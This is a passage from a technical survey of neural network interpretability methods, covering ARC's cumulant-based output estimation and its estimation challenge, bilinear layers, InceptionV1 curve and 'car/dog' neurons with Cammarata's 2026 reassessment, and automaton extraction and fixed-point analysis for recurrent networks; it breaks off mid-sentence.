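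The calculation starts with the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, their means are 0, their variances are 1 and all other cumulants are 0. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ changes the cumulants in a way that can be computed exactly. A mean vector $\mu$ becomes $W\mu$, a covariance matrix $C$ becomes $WCW^\top$, and a third-order cumulant is multiplied by $W$ along each of its three indices. ReLU is harder to handle, so the method replaces it with a series of polynomials, chosen to fit best for inputs with the current mean and variance, and uses the series to compute the output's cumulants from the input's. It then discards all cumulants above some order $K$ and moves on to the next layer. After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimate of the network's average output.

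Discarding terms means assuming they are zero. The crudest version keeps only each neuron's mean and variance and treats the neurons as unrelated. Christiano, Neyman and Xu discussed this kind of reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). The presumption is that two quantities are independent. If someone points out a connection between them, the estimate has to change.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Let $Z$ be normal with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and let two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-Z)$. Each has a mean of $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$. If they were independent, the mean of their product would be

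$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\times\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}=\frac{s^2}{2\pi}\approx0.159\,s^2$$

The true value is 0 because one of the two neurons is always off. This case occurs in the ten-parameter network, which stores its first number in such a pair.

Keeping the covariance repairs the estimate. For two normal inputs $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the covariance after ReLU is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_1),\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_2)]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{a_k b_k}{k!}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_1,Z_2]^k$$

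where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the coefficients of the polynomial series for the two neurons. In the example, the covariance of $Z$ and $-Z$ is $-s^2$. The first coefficient is $1/2$ for both neurons and the second is $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the first two terms are $-s^2/4$ and $s^2/4\pi$. Adding the first term to the independent estimate changes it from $0.159\,s^2$ to $-0.091\,s^2$. The second term brings it to $-0.011\,s^2$, the next one that isn't zero brings it to $-0.005\,s^2$, and the full series gives 0.

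The series converges fairly slowly here because the two inputs are perfectly negatively correlated. For a correlation of $\rho$, the $k$th term is proportional to $\rho^k$. In a random network of width $n$, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt n$, or 1/16 at a width of 256, so the later terms are soon negligible.

### Faster than sampling on wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, May 2026) analyses the method's accuracy and the computation it needs. The networks it studies are plain, untrained MLPs with random weights, so they contain no algorithm to discover. ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction, with these networks as the base case because every network starts out with random weights.

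The typical squared error falls as $1/n^K$, so each further order of cumulants divides it by roughly the width. But each order also multiplies the number of cumulants to track. At a width of 256, there are 65,536 of second order, about 17 million of third order and over 4 billion of fourth order. Wu and colleagues reduced the number of values to store by representing the highest-order cumulants as products of smaller arrays.

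With this saving, reaching a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for random sampling, so the advantage grows in proportion to the width $n$. The proof holds for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and small enough errors. The researchers expect it to extend to ReLU, which they used in their experiments.

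The basic method also needed two corrections. A neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, however wide the network, so terms in which the same neuron appears more than once do not become negligible. The corrected method computes these terms more carefully, and for odd $K$ it also keeps one summary number from the next order up. Without the corrections, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

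For networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some cases they reached the same error with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

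The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that a neuron output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average was the probability of crossing the threshold. The third-order version estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much computation would usually produce no such event. ARC is interested in this because ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid a dangerous event that never appears in the training samples.

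### The estimation challenge

Depth is the method's main weakness on random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error, relative to that of a single sample, is at most $(L/n)^K$ times a constant that depends on $K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. Hilton and colleagues said when they announced the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge that their methods "break down as the depth grows" and that they were very confident there was room for improvement.

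Contestants write a program that receives a network's weights and predicts the average activation of every neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd, the platform that runs the contest, counts the arithmetic operations the program performs. The score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the compute budget used, with a minimum set for that fraction, and lower scores are better.

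The first prize phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, and sampling won. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that the best published entries ran each network on carefully chosen inputs instead of random ones. A popular choice was a set of 66,048 directions spread evenly around a sphere. In one team's comparison, random inputs gave more than twice the error of a similar evenly spread set. The same team also entered a cumulant method with a compressed fourth order, which had about eight times the error of the evenly spread inputs.

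*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) examines why a method of this kind lost. On the contest's networks, tracking the full set of third-order cumulants through 32 layers would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole compute budget. Pepper's entry instead tracked a much smaller summary, which explained only about half the variance of the true third-order values in the deeper layers, compared with 93% for the full set. The entry's error was about four times that of well-spread sampling with the same compute. When Pepper inserted the true means and covariances at every layer, however, the error fell to about a fifth of sampling's. The ReLU formulas were therefore accurate enough, and the difficulty was estimating the statistics deep in the network.

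For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. This reduces $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjecture is right, this alone shrinks the bound for a third-order method by a factor of about 500.

The result did reverse. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order entry that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on the new networks. Its squared error was about 1/180 that of ARC's example program, which stops at covariances. On September 10, 2026, the entry ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard. The leading entry, whose creator had not published the method, had about 20% less error and used 16% of the budget instead of 25%. These rankings were provisional because the prizes depend on a rerun with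 new networks after the October 17 submission deadline.

504aldo's measurements also show why deeper networks require more computation. Every ReLU layer adds its own departure from a normal distribution, and the later layers pass all of these on. When 504aldo kept only the contributions of the four or five most recent layers, the error rose at least sixfold. Including some fourth-order information was computationally feasible for the entry only because, at each layer, most of the relevant numbers were nearly a constant multiple of the covariances. Nobody has explained why this pattern occurs. Another contestant tested it on a different set of fourth-order quantities and found that it held in the first layer but had almost disappeared by the fifteenth.

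Depth may not be what prevents the method from being applied to large models, which tend to be much wider than they are deep. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a depth-to-width ratio of 1/128, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, but its weights were not random.

### What training changes

A neuron in a wide random network adds up many small, nearly independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to normal, so the low-order cumulants describe it well. Training adjusts the weights together, which can make the contributions dependent in ways that strongly affect the output. $\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-Z)$ are a mild example, because their dependence already appears in the covariance.

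A relation among many neurons can be undetectable in low-order cumulants. Suppose nine quantities are each independently $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and a tenth is their product. Any nine of the ten are independent, so every cumulant that relates different quantities is zero up to the ninth order. The tenth-order cumulant of all ten is nonzero and contains the whole relation. Tracking every tenth-order cumulant in a layer of 256 neurons would take about $10^{24}$ numbers, although only one is needed here.

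ARC hopes to solve this with "advice", extra information specifying which higher-order terms the estimator should track in a particular network. In the example, the advice would only have to list the ten quantities. A separate algorithm would update the advice after each training step, which is the inductive step in ARC's analogy. Eric (2025), in *ARC progress update*, suggests that this algorithm could monitor training and build up an explanation as the network acquires its structure. If it took as much computing time as the training itself, the total computing time would double, which Eric considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

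In one proposal, the advice describes a more structured random distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have come, and the estimator could then treat whatever is left over as random. ARC doesn't think this quite works as stated, because a network might scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse and then base its behaviour on the result. A short description of the weights would not help much with such a network, because the structure would be in the scrambled output.

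There is little evidence so far that any of this works on trained networks. Eric says that by late 2025 ARC had made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Wu and colleagues used cumulant estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The smaller network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees cover only random networks.

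ARC's executive director sets out the wider bet as two claims in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first, which the director thinks is very likely, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second, which the director puts at "less than 50-50", is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, the director thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

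The argument for the riskier part draws on the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand too. Training finds much more complicated patterns automatically, so a similar automatic search might find the explanations. But mathematicians choose which patterns to study, and probably prefer ones that look explicable, while training keeps whatever lowers the loss. The 432-parameter network in ARC's AlgZoo collection is some evidence against the bet, because training found it easily and ARC's researchers have still not explained it.

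To work on convolutional networks, cumulant propagation would have to track the correlations between activations at neighbouring positions. These correlations are strong even when the weights are random, because neighbouring windows share most of their pixels. The method would also need a formula for the distribution of natural images, which nobody has. Wu and colleagues list handling inputs known only through examples as an open problem.

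A recurrent network uses the same matrix at every step, so after the first step the state depends on the weights about to act on it. This breaks the error analysis's assumption that each layer has independent random weights. A recurrent network run on a long sequence also counts as a deep network. Attention multiplies three quantities that all depend on the input: the query, the key and the information it moves. Cumulants can handle these products, but they require higher orders. Converting the query-key matches into percentages is harder to handle, because it divides one sum of exponentials by another, and the average of that ratio has no simple formula.

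### Layers built to be analysed

Another option is to remove the troublesome nonlinearity before training. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each hidden unit and multiplies them:

$$h=(Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. Many current language models use a similar layer that also applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of the two vectors. The bilinear layer omits that function but is still nonlinear, because it multiplies inputs together. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) found that transformers with bilinear layers performed about as well as those with more common kinds of layer.

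Suppose an output of the network is a weighted sum of the hidden units, with weights $u_a$. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ for unit $a$, the output is

$$y=\sum_a u_a\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=x^\top Qx,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_a u_a\,(w_av_a^\top+v_aw_a^\top)$$

The matrix $Q$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ of length 1 and real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

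$$y=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. The layer measures how strongly the input matches the pattern, squares the result, and adds it to the output if the eigenvalue is positive or subtracts it if the eigenvalue is negative. The formula is exact for every input, and finding the patterns requires no data.

The simplest example is a single unit that multiplies two inputs. Its eigenvalues are $1/2$ and $-1/2$, and its eigenvectors point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which gives

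$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The unit can be seen as weighing how much the inputs agree against how much they differ. Because of the squares, an input and its negative give the same output, unless the layer also receives a constant input.

The method is useful only if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, because a long list of patterns would be no more useful than a long list of regions. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues found that this was often the case. They trained single-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, and the leading eigenvectors for a digit looked like pieces of its pen strokes. The eigenvectors looked noisier in networks that had overfitted, so the researchers could see overfitting in the weights. They also used eigenvectors to design small changes to an image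 that made a network misclassify it.

Pearce and colleagues then studied small language models and found a circuit that combines a negation with a word such as "good" or "bad". They used the weights to work out how the features interact. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, so finding the features depended on data.

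Depth is a problem here too. One bilinear layer computes a polynomial of degree 2, and each further layer doubles the degree, so ten layers reach degree 1,024. No single matrix describes the whole computation, and the eigenvectors of each matrix explain only one layer. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025), Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues presented an algorithm that simplifies a stack of such layers without writing out the full polynomial. They found that a multilayer network trained on photographs of house numbers also had a fairly simple structure and was no less accurate than ordinary networks. This result is encouraging, but recognising house numbers is an easy task.

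The method also works only on networks built this way from the start, so it can't explain existing ReLU networks. A convolutional version needs little new mathematics, because the same matrix $Q$ applies to every window of the image. Researchers have tried this version in game-playing agents. In a recurrent network, the polynomial's degree would double at each time step. Attention is already partly bilinear, because the match between a query and a key is a product of two weighted sums, and one can analyse the matrix behind it in much the same way. Without the step that turns matches into percentages, an attention head would be a polynomial of degree 3, and its weights would describe it completely. Because of that step and the rescaling between transformer layers, the eigenvectors show which tokens match but not how much information moves between them.

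## Which methods extend to convolutional networks?

Images have too many pixels for anyone to list a network's linear regions. Reading the weights directly works better, because a convolutional network has few distinct weights for its size. For example, a layer that receives 64 channels on a 56-by-56 grid and produces 64 channels on the same grid has 200,704 inputs and as many outputs. Connecting every input to every output would take about 40 billion weights. If each output depends only on a 3-by-3 window, about 116 million weights remain. A convolutional layer also uses the same weights in every window, which leaves 36,864.

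Explaining one of the 64 filters explains what it computes at all 3,136 positions. For example, suppose three input channels mark short strokes in a drawing that rise, stay flat or fall from left to right. A filter has a weight of 1 for a rising stroke at the left of its window, 1 for a flat stroke at the top and 1 for a falling stroke at the right. Its other weights are 0 and its bias is −2. An arch contains all three strokes, so the output is 3 − 2 = 1. A straight line contains at most one of them, so the output is at most −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The filter therefore responds to arches anywhere in the drawing.

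This kind of reading assumes that position matters little. The assumption suits InceptionV1, an image classifier Google published in 2014, because it averages each channel over the whole image just before scoring the categories. VGG-16, another 2014 classifier, has separate weights for every position at that stage. Its first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights, roughly three-quarters of the network's total, and weight sharing doesn't help in reading them. Even in a convolutional layer, windows that overlap the border contain zeros in place of the missing pixels, so later layers can pick up some information about position.

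It also assumes that filters are local. A single filter is local, but each 3-by-3 layer widens the patch of image that a neuron depends on by two pixels, so after ten layers the patch is 21 by 21 pixels. Pooling widens it much faster. A late neuron's weights connect it to other neurons, not pixels, so a person can read them only after working out what those neurons do.

### Feature visualisation

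InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, counting each filter once. Its training data, ImageNet, consists of photographs in 1,000 categories. To find out what a neuron in such a network responds to, researchers often use feature visualisation. They start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to increase the neuron's activation. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes this as using the network in the opposite direction from usual, since it starts from activations and produces an image. The image is an approximate solution to

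$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\big[a_k(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for images that look like noise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

If we ignore the penalty and fix the sum of squared pixel values, a first-layer neuron's weighted sum $w\cdot x$ is largest when the image $x$ is proportional to the filter $w$, so the best image is a picture of the filter. Deeper neurons have no such formula, and the image found depends on the starting noise and the penalty.

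Feature visualisation relies on the assumption that the images which activate a neuron most strongly reveal its role. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 1 for a V shape and by 0.2 for fur. An image optimised to activate the neuron will combine the two into a furry V, which a viewer could easily take for a cat's face. Researchers also look at the photographs that activate the neuron most, but these depend on the collection they search. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists explanations that change with the dataset among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons.

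Single neurons in image networks are still worth studying. Researchers compared them with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer, using images in which people had labelled objects, parts, textures and colours. The single neurons matched the labels significantly better, so they are more than an arbitrary way of dividing up a layer.

### Curve detectors, learned and hand-written

The most thorough explanation of a part of InceptionV1 covers ten neurons in its fifth layer, 3b. Each responds to curves at a different angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, gives several reasons for choosing these neurons. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons track meaningful properties of images, but most accepted that first-layer neurons detect edges, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Curves are also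 easy to draw artificially, and few layers separate these neurons from the pixels.

The researchers could therefore measure each neuron's response to artificial curves of many radii and angles, without relying on visualisations or on the curves that happened to appear in photographs. As a curve rotates, one neuron's activation falls and the next one's rises.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) works out the algorithm from the weights. The first layers combine edges into lines and then into rough curves. A curve detector in 3b has positive weights from earlier curve detectors with a similar angle, arranged along the arc it responds to, and negative weights from those that bend the opposite way. The arch filter above is a very simple version of this. The detectors for other angles have roughly the same weights, but rotated, so one explanation covers all ten neurons, even though the network's design doesn't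 require them to be rotated copies.

The team then tested the explanation by building substitutes for the learned neurons without any training. They wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers, ending with a set of curve detectors. These detectors responded to curves across a range of radii and angles in approximately the same way as the learned ones.

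This is much better evidence than a convincing picture, because a mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to produce the right responses. It is also the closest that work on InceptionV1 comes to the complete explanations of small networks. But it covers only ten of the 480 neurons in 3b. These ten are early in the network, where a few layers of edges and lines are enough to explain a neuron, and they respond to a feature that can be described with two numbers.

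### Car and dog neurons

The later layers looked far less orderly. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the middle of InceptionV1 in which one neuron responded to cars, with windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread into several neurons that looked like dog detectors. *Zoom In*, an essay they published with colleagues in 2020, presented this as an example of superposition. Dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place, so a later layer could recover the car signal from the combination of active "dog" neurons.

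Another well-known neuron, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the last layer, researchers found almost no neurons they could easily interpret. These observations helped persuade many researchers that they would have to untangle a network's activations before explaining them.

Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for untangling activations, and Gorton applied them to the first five layers of InceptionV1 in 2024. At each position in an image, the layer's activations form a vector $a$. The autoencoder computes

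$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_ea+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_df+b_d$$

and training minimises $\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat a$ accurate, and the second keeps most of the features $f_i$ at zero. For 3b, Gorton used eight times as many features as neurons, or 3,840. Weight sharing makes the method easy to apply, because one autoencoder serves every position and a single image supplies 784 training examples for this layer.

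Gorton found features for curves at angles between those that the ten known curve neurons detect. Some neurons that researchers had been unable to interpret contributed to interpretable features, and some polysemantic neurons split into simpler features. The new curve features are weak evidence for superposition, because an autoencoder could find them even if no neuron mixed unrelated things. A curve at an in-between angle partially activates the two neighbouring neurons, and an autoencoder with thousands of spare features can assign one to that combination. It could divide the continuous range of angles almost as finely as its size allowed.

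*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends this work using autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of features active at once. Many of InceptionV1's layers apply filters of several sizes in parallel branches, and similar features tended to appear in the same branch. The study also gives examples of features that seem to span multiple layers. It presents these findings as progress on parts of the network, which has yet to be explained as a whole.

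### Cammarata's reversal

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the famous examples had been mistakes. If the network had hidden the car signal among dog neurons, some later neuron should combine their outputs to recover the signal, but Cammarata found that "nothing reads that combination". Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The new explanation is that the "dog" neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata's team reached this explanation by using AI agents to trace the circuit and cut connections in it. The signal for a front-facing car passes through these neurons and continues to the parts of the network that classify cars and dogs. Dogs had filled the visualisations because ImageNet has many more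 pictures of dogs than of cars, and the optimisation kept producing dogs.

The neuron for cats and cars has a similar explanation. It responds to a sharp V shape that widens outwards, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) adds that fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, rounded shapes suppress it. The V-shape explanation is fairly persuasive because a neuron that detected only cats and cars would not respond to flames. Artificial Vs of many widths and angles would test the explanation more directly than photographs, as artificial curves did for the curve detectors.

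The team also adjusted the penalty used in visualising neurons so that the synthetic image would activate the network along the same path as real photographs. Earlier visualisations had included whiskers and fur that increased the activation slightly but had little to do with a neuron's role. The researchers also studied which images suppress each neuron most. In InceptionV1, these images show only what cancels the neuron's response, because ReLU outputs zero whether a neuron is strongly suppressed or just inactive.

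### Retraining the network

Cammarata trained a newer network and, more surprisingly, found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. The network followed ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design with residual connections, which add each block's output to a running sum, as in a transformer. A block therefore doesn't have to use its own neurons to copy information that a later block needs. The original InceptionV1 sends all its information through every layer, and Cammarata thinks that this and other design problems made its later layers "overflow". DeepTech深科技 reports that the two networks had the same training data and a similar number of parameters, but their designs differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from residual connections.

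Cammarata also trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all "broadly legible". This claim is looser than the 99–100% figure, which is for the last layer of a network of the original size. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

The team judged whether a neuron was readable mainly from the adjusted visualisations and the images that excite or suppress it. People are good at finding a theme in a set of pictures, so this is a more generous test than the one for curve detectors. Predicting what will activate a neuron is a more demanding test. Cammarata's team used it on language models, where an AI agent was given only a description of a neuron and had to write new texts that would activate it. An equivalent test for images could use a description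 to produce new pictures that should activate the neuron, along with similar ones that should have no effect.

The last layer may also be an easy place to find readable neurons. InceptionV1's has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 categories, so a network with a last layer of about that width would have little need to use one neuron for several categories. The original network had the same number and was still hard to read, which supports Cammarata's view that design matters. But a layer with enough neurons is a weak test of what happens when a layer has too few.

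Cammarata tested that case by retraining InceptionV1 with 10 neurons in layer 3b instead of 480. The network has no residual connections, so information can't bypass this layer, and superposition seemed likely there if it occurs at all. 高 reports that all ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing the ten separate curve detectors, and two others responded to various round shapes.

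This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated things whenever they run short of neurons. It is weaker evidence against superposition, which works well only if features seldom occur together, because curves, edges and textures occur together in almost every photograph. If the superposition hypothesis is right, there should be more mixing of rare, specific features, such as particular animals and vehicles, which appear in later layers.

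高 also reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that these features may be products of the autoencoder rather than of the network. Gorton, by contrast, found some features that were simpler than the neurons they came from. How broadly a feature responds depends on the autoencoder's size and on how heavily training penalises active features, so neither result can be assumed to hold for autoencoders in general.

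### Related things or unrelated things

Cammarata doesn't claim that every neuron has a single job. Even after retraining, the original InceptionV1 design produces messy deep layers. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one thing gradually comes to respond to related things during training. 高 describes a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers. It extends to other yellow objects, then to round ones, then to dogs through things found in flower fields, and finally to green broccoli. Each step makes sense, although the first and last items seem unrelated.

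This may explain how the mixture arose, but a functional explanation also has to cover what information the neuron's activation gives the next layer. If a neuron responds equally to rapeseed and broccoli, its activation alone doesn't show which one is present, whatever path training took. Knowing the path might help someone guess what else the neuron responds to, but only other neurons can resolve the ambiguity in a particular decision.

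Most public criticism has addressed Cammarata's broader conclusions. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of modular addition, also disputes the essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). DeepTech深科技 notes that superposition has its own theoretical and experimental support, which the new findings don't overturn.

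None of these objections shows that the V-shape account is wrong. Hilton's also applies to some extent to image networks, because labeling every neuron in the last layer doesn't come close to explaining how the network gets its answers. ARC would want to deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, and a list of labels doesn't make that possible. Researchers know what the curve detectors respond to and how the weights produce that response, but for most later neurons they know only what the neurons respond to.

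Other measurements also complicate Cammarata's view, reported by 高, that better models are easier to interpret. Researchers have built an automated score for how well example images reveal what a unit responds to. Across many vision models, the score tends to be lower for models that classify images more accurately, and it varies with a layer's width and its place in the network. Cammarata's adjusted visualisations might raise the newer models' scores, but testing this would require applying them to both old and new models.

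## Which methods extend to recurrent networks?

Recurrent networks reuse their weights over time, much as convolutional layers reuse theirs across an image. A convolutional filter that detects arches in one corner detects them everywhere, because the layer's windows don't feed into one another. But a recurrent network takes its own earlier state as input, so a neuron's role can change over time. In the hand-built network that finds the smaller of two numbers, for instance, neuron $u$ helps to store the first number at one step and compares the two numbers at the next.

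Ablation and activation patching work as usual on any recurrent network once it is written out as a deep network with one layer per time step. But the resulting explanation covers only sequences with that number of steps. Explaining the network on sequences of any length requires describing both the states it can be in and the rule that updates them.

### Extracting an automaton

The oldest approach sorts the network's hidden states into a finite number of groups and treats each group as one state of a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, each marked accept or reject, and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. For example, an automaton with four states can check that a string of 0s and 1s never contains three 0s in a row. Three of the states record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one or two, and the fourth is for strings that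 have already contained three in a row.

If a recurrent network has learned such a rule, its hidden states should form clusters that behave like the automaton's states. Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted complete automata from trained networks this way in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992). Omlin and Giles examined how good the extracted automata were in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996).

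Their method cuts each neuron's range, from 0 to 1, into $q$ equal intervals. With $N$ neurons, this divides the space of hidden states into $q^N$ cells. Starting from the network's initial state, the method feeds in every possible symbol and records which cell the network lands in. Each newly reached cell becomes a state of the automaton, and the first hidden state to land there stands for the whole cell. The process ends when no symbol leads to a new cell, and a standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically.

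Different values of $q$ can produce different automata that all classify the training strings correctly. Omlin and Giles recommend choosing the smallest of these. They trained 25 networks, each with eight state neurons, on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton, and tested the networks and the extracted automata on random strings of length 1,000. The networks misclassified 4.59% of the test strings. The smallest automata that fitted the training data misclassified 0.02%, and the other automata that fitted it misclassified 4.41%.

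This result is more useful for recovering the rule than for explaining the network. The network makes mistakes on long strings because its hidden states become unstable. An automaton's states can't drift, so the extracted machine describes the rule that the network approximates but leaves out the network's errors.

The number of cells is another problem. Even if each neuron's range is just cut in half, 50 neurons give $2^{50}$ cells, or about $10^{15}$. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) reports that this method did not finish within 1,000 seconds on networks of 50 neurons or more. The partial automata it produced often had over 60,000 states, although ten would have been enough for the rules the networks had been trained on.

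Weiss and colleagues instead used the network as an oracle for L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a given string, which they could answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network and, if not, on which string they differ. Answering the second query exactly is probably intractable, so the researchers approximated the answer with a rough partition of the hidden states, which starts as a single cell.

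Suppose two strings lead the network to the same cell but lead the proposed automaton to different states. Some continuation must then make the automaton accept one string and reject the other. The researchers add that continuation to both strings and run the network on them. If the network classifies either extended string differently from the automaton, L\* can use that string as a counterexample. If the classifications match, the partition was too coarse, and the researchers split the cell.

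The number of neurons affects this method much less. Weiss and colleagues tested it on GRUs and LSTMs, two popular designs with gates that control how much of the old state is kept. For GRUs with layers of 50 to 500 neurons, trained on random ten-state rules, the method usually extracted automata with 10 or 11 states within 30 seconds. These agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of strings on average, including strings of length 1,000. The method recovered the exact training rule in 36 of 54 runs on GRUs and LSTMs. In one run it accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly, because the partition was too coarse to reveal the difference.

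The method also found mistakes that ordinary testing missed. One LSTM classified simple email addresses with perfect accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method never found a good automaton for this network. After about three minutes it produced one with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network learned a function too complicated for any small automaton.

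Automaton extraction therefore needs a finite set of input symbols and a network with few distinct states. Even a simple rule like bracket matching can require too many states, because a machine has to count how many brackets are open, and no finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting. On networks trained to match brackets, nearly every counterexample led L\* to an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, up to eight. The AlgZoo networks read real numbers, so they don't have a finite set of input symbols.

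An automaton from L\* describes the network's behavior, but its states needn't correspond to anything a neuron computes. The algorithm builds the automaton from the network's outputs and uses the hidden states only to look for counterexamples. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between today's circuit research and the automaton extraction of the 1990s. That older method resembles circuit research more closely than L\* does, because it derives the automaton's states from the network's hidden states.

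### Fixed points and slow points

Many networks store quantities that vary continuously, and a small set of groups can't describe these well. Fixed-point analysis looks instead for hidden states that the network leaves unchanged. If the input is held constant and the update is $h_{t+1}=G(h_t)$, a fixed point is a state $h^*$ with $G(h^*)=h^*$. Close to it, the network is nearly linear:

$$h_{t+1}-h^*\approx J\,(h_t-h^*)$$

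The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of $G$ at $h^*$. If the state is displaced from $h^*$ along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement by $\lambda$, so after $n$ steps it is $\lambda^n$ times its original size. For 100 steps,

$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37,\qquad 0.9^{100}\approx0.00003$$

Near a fixed point, a signal with an eigenvalue of 0.99 halves every 69 steps, so 37% of it remains after 100 steps. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, it halves about every seven steps, and almost nothing remains after 100. A small difference in the weights can therefore determine whether a network still has information from the start of a paragraph when it reaches the end. If an eigenvalue is above 1, the state moves away from the fixed point.

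A single neuron with the update $h\leftarrow\tanh(2h)$ shows how fixed points can store information. It has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.96. At 0 the derivative is 2, so a small displacement roughly doubles at each step. At the other two it is about 0.17, so small displacements shrink quickly. Positive starting values end up near 0.96 and negative ones near −0.96, with the unstable point at 0 as the boundary, so the neuron stores one bit.

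In a large network, the fixed points have to be found numerically. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, start from states that the network passes through while doing its task and adjust them to minimise

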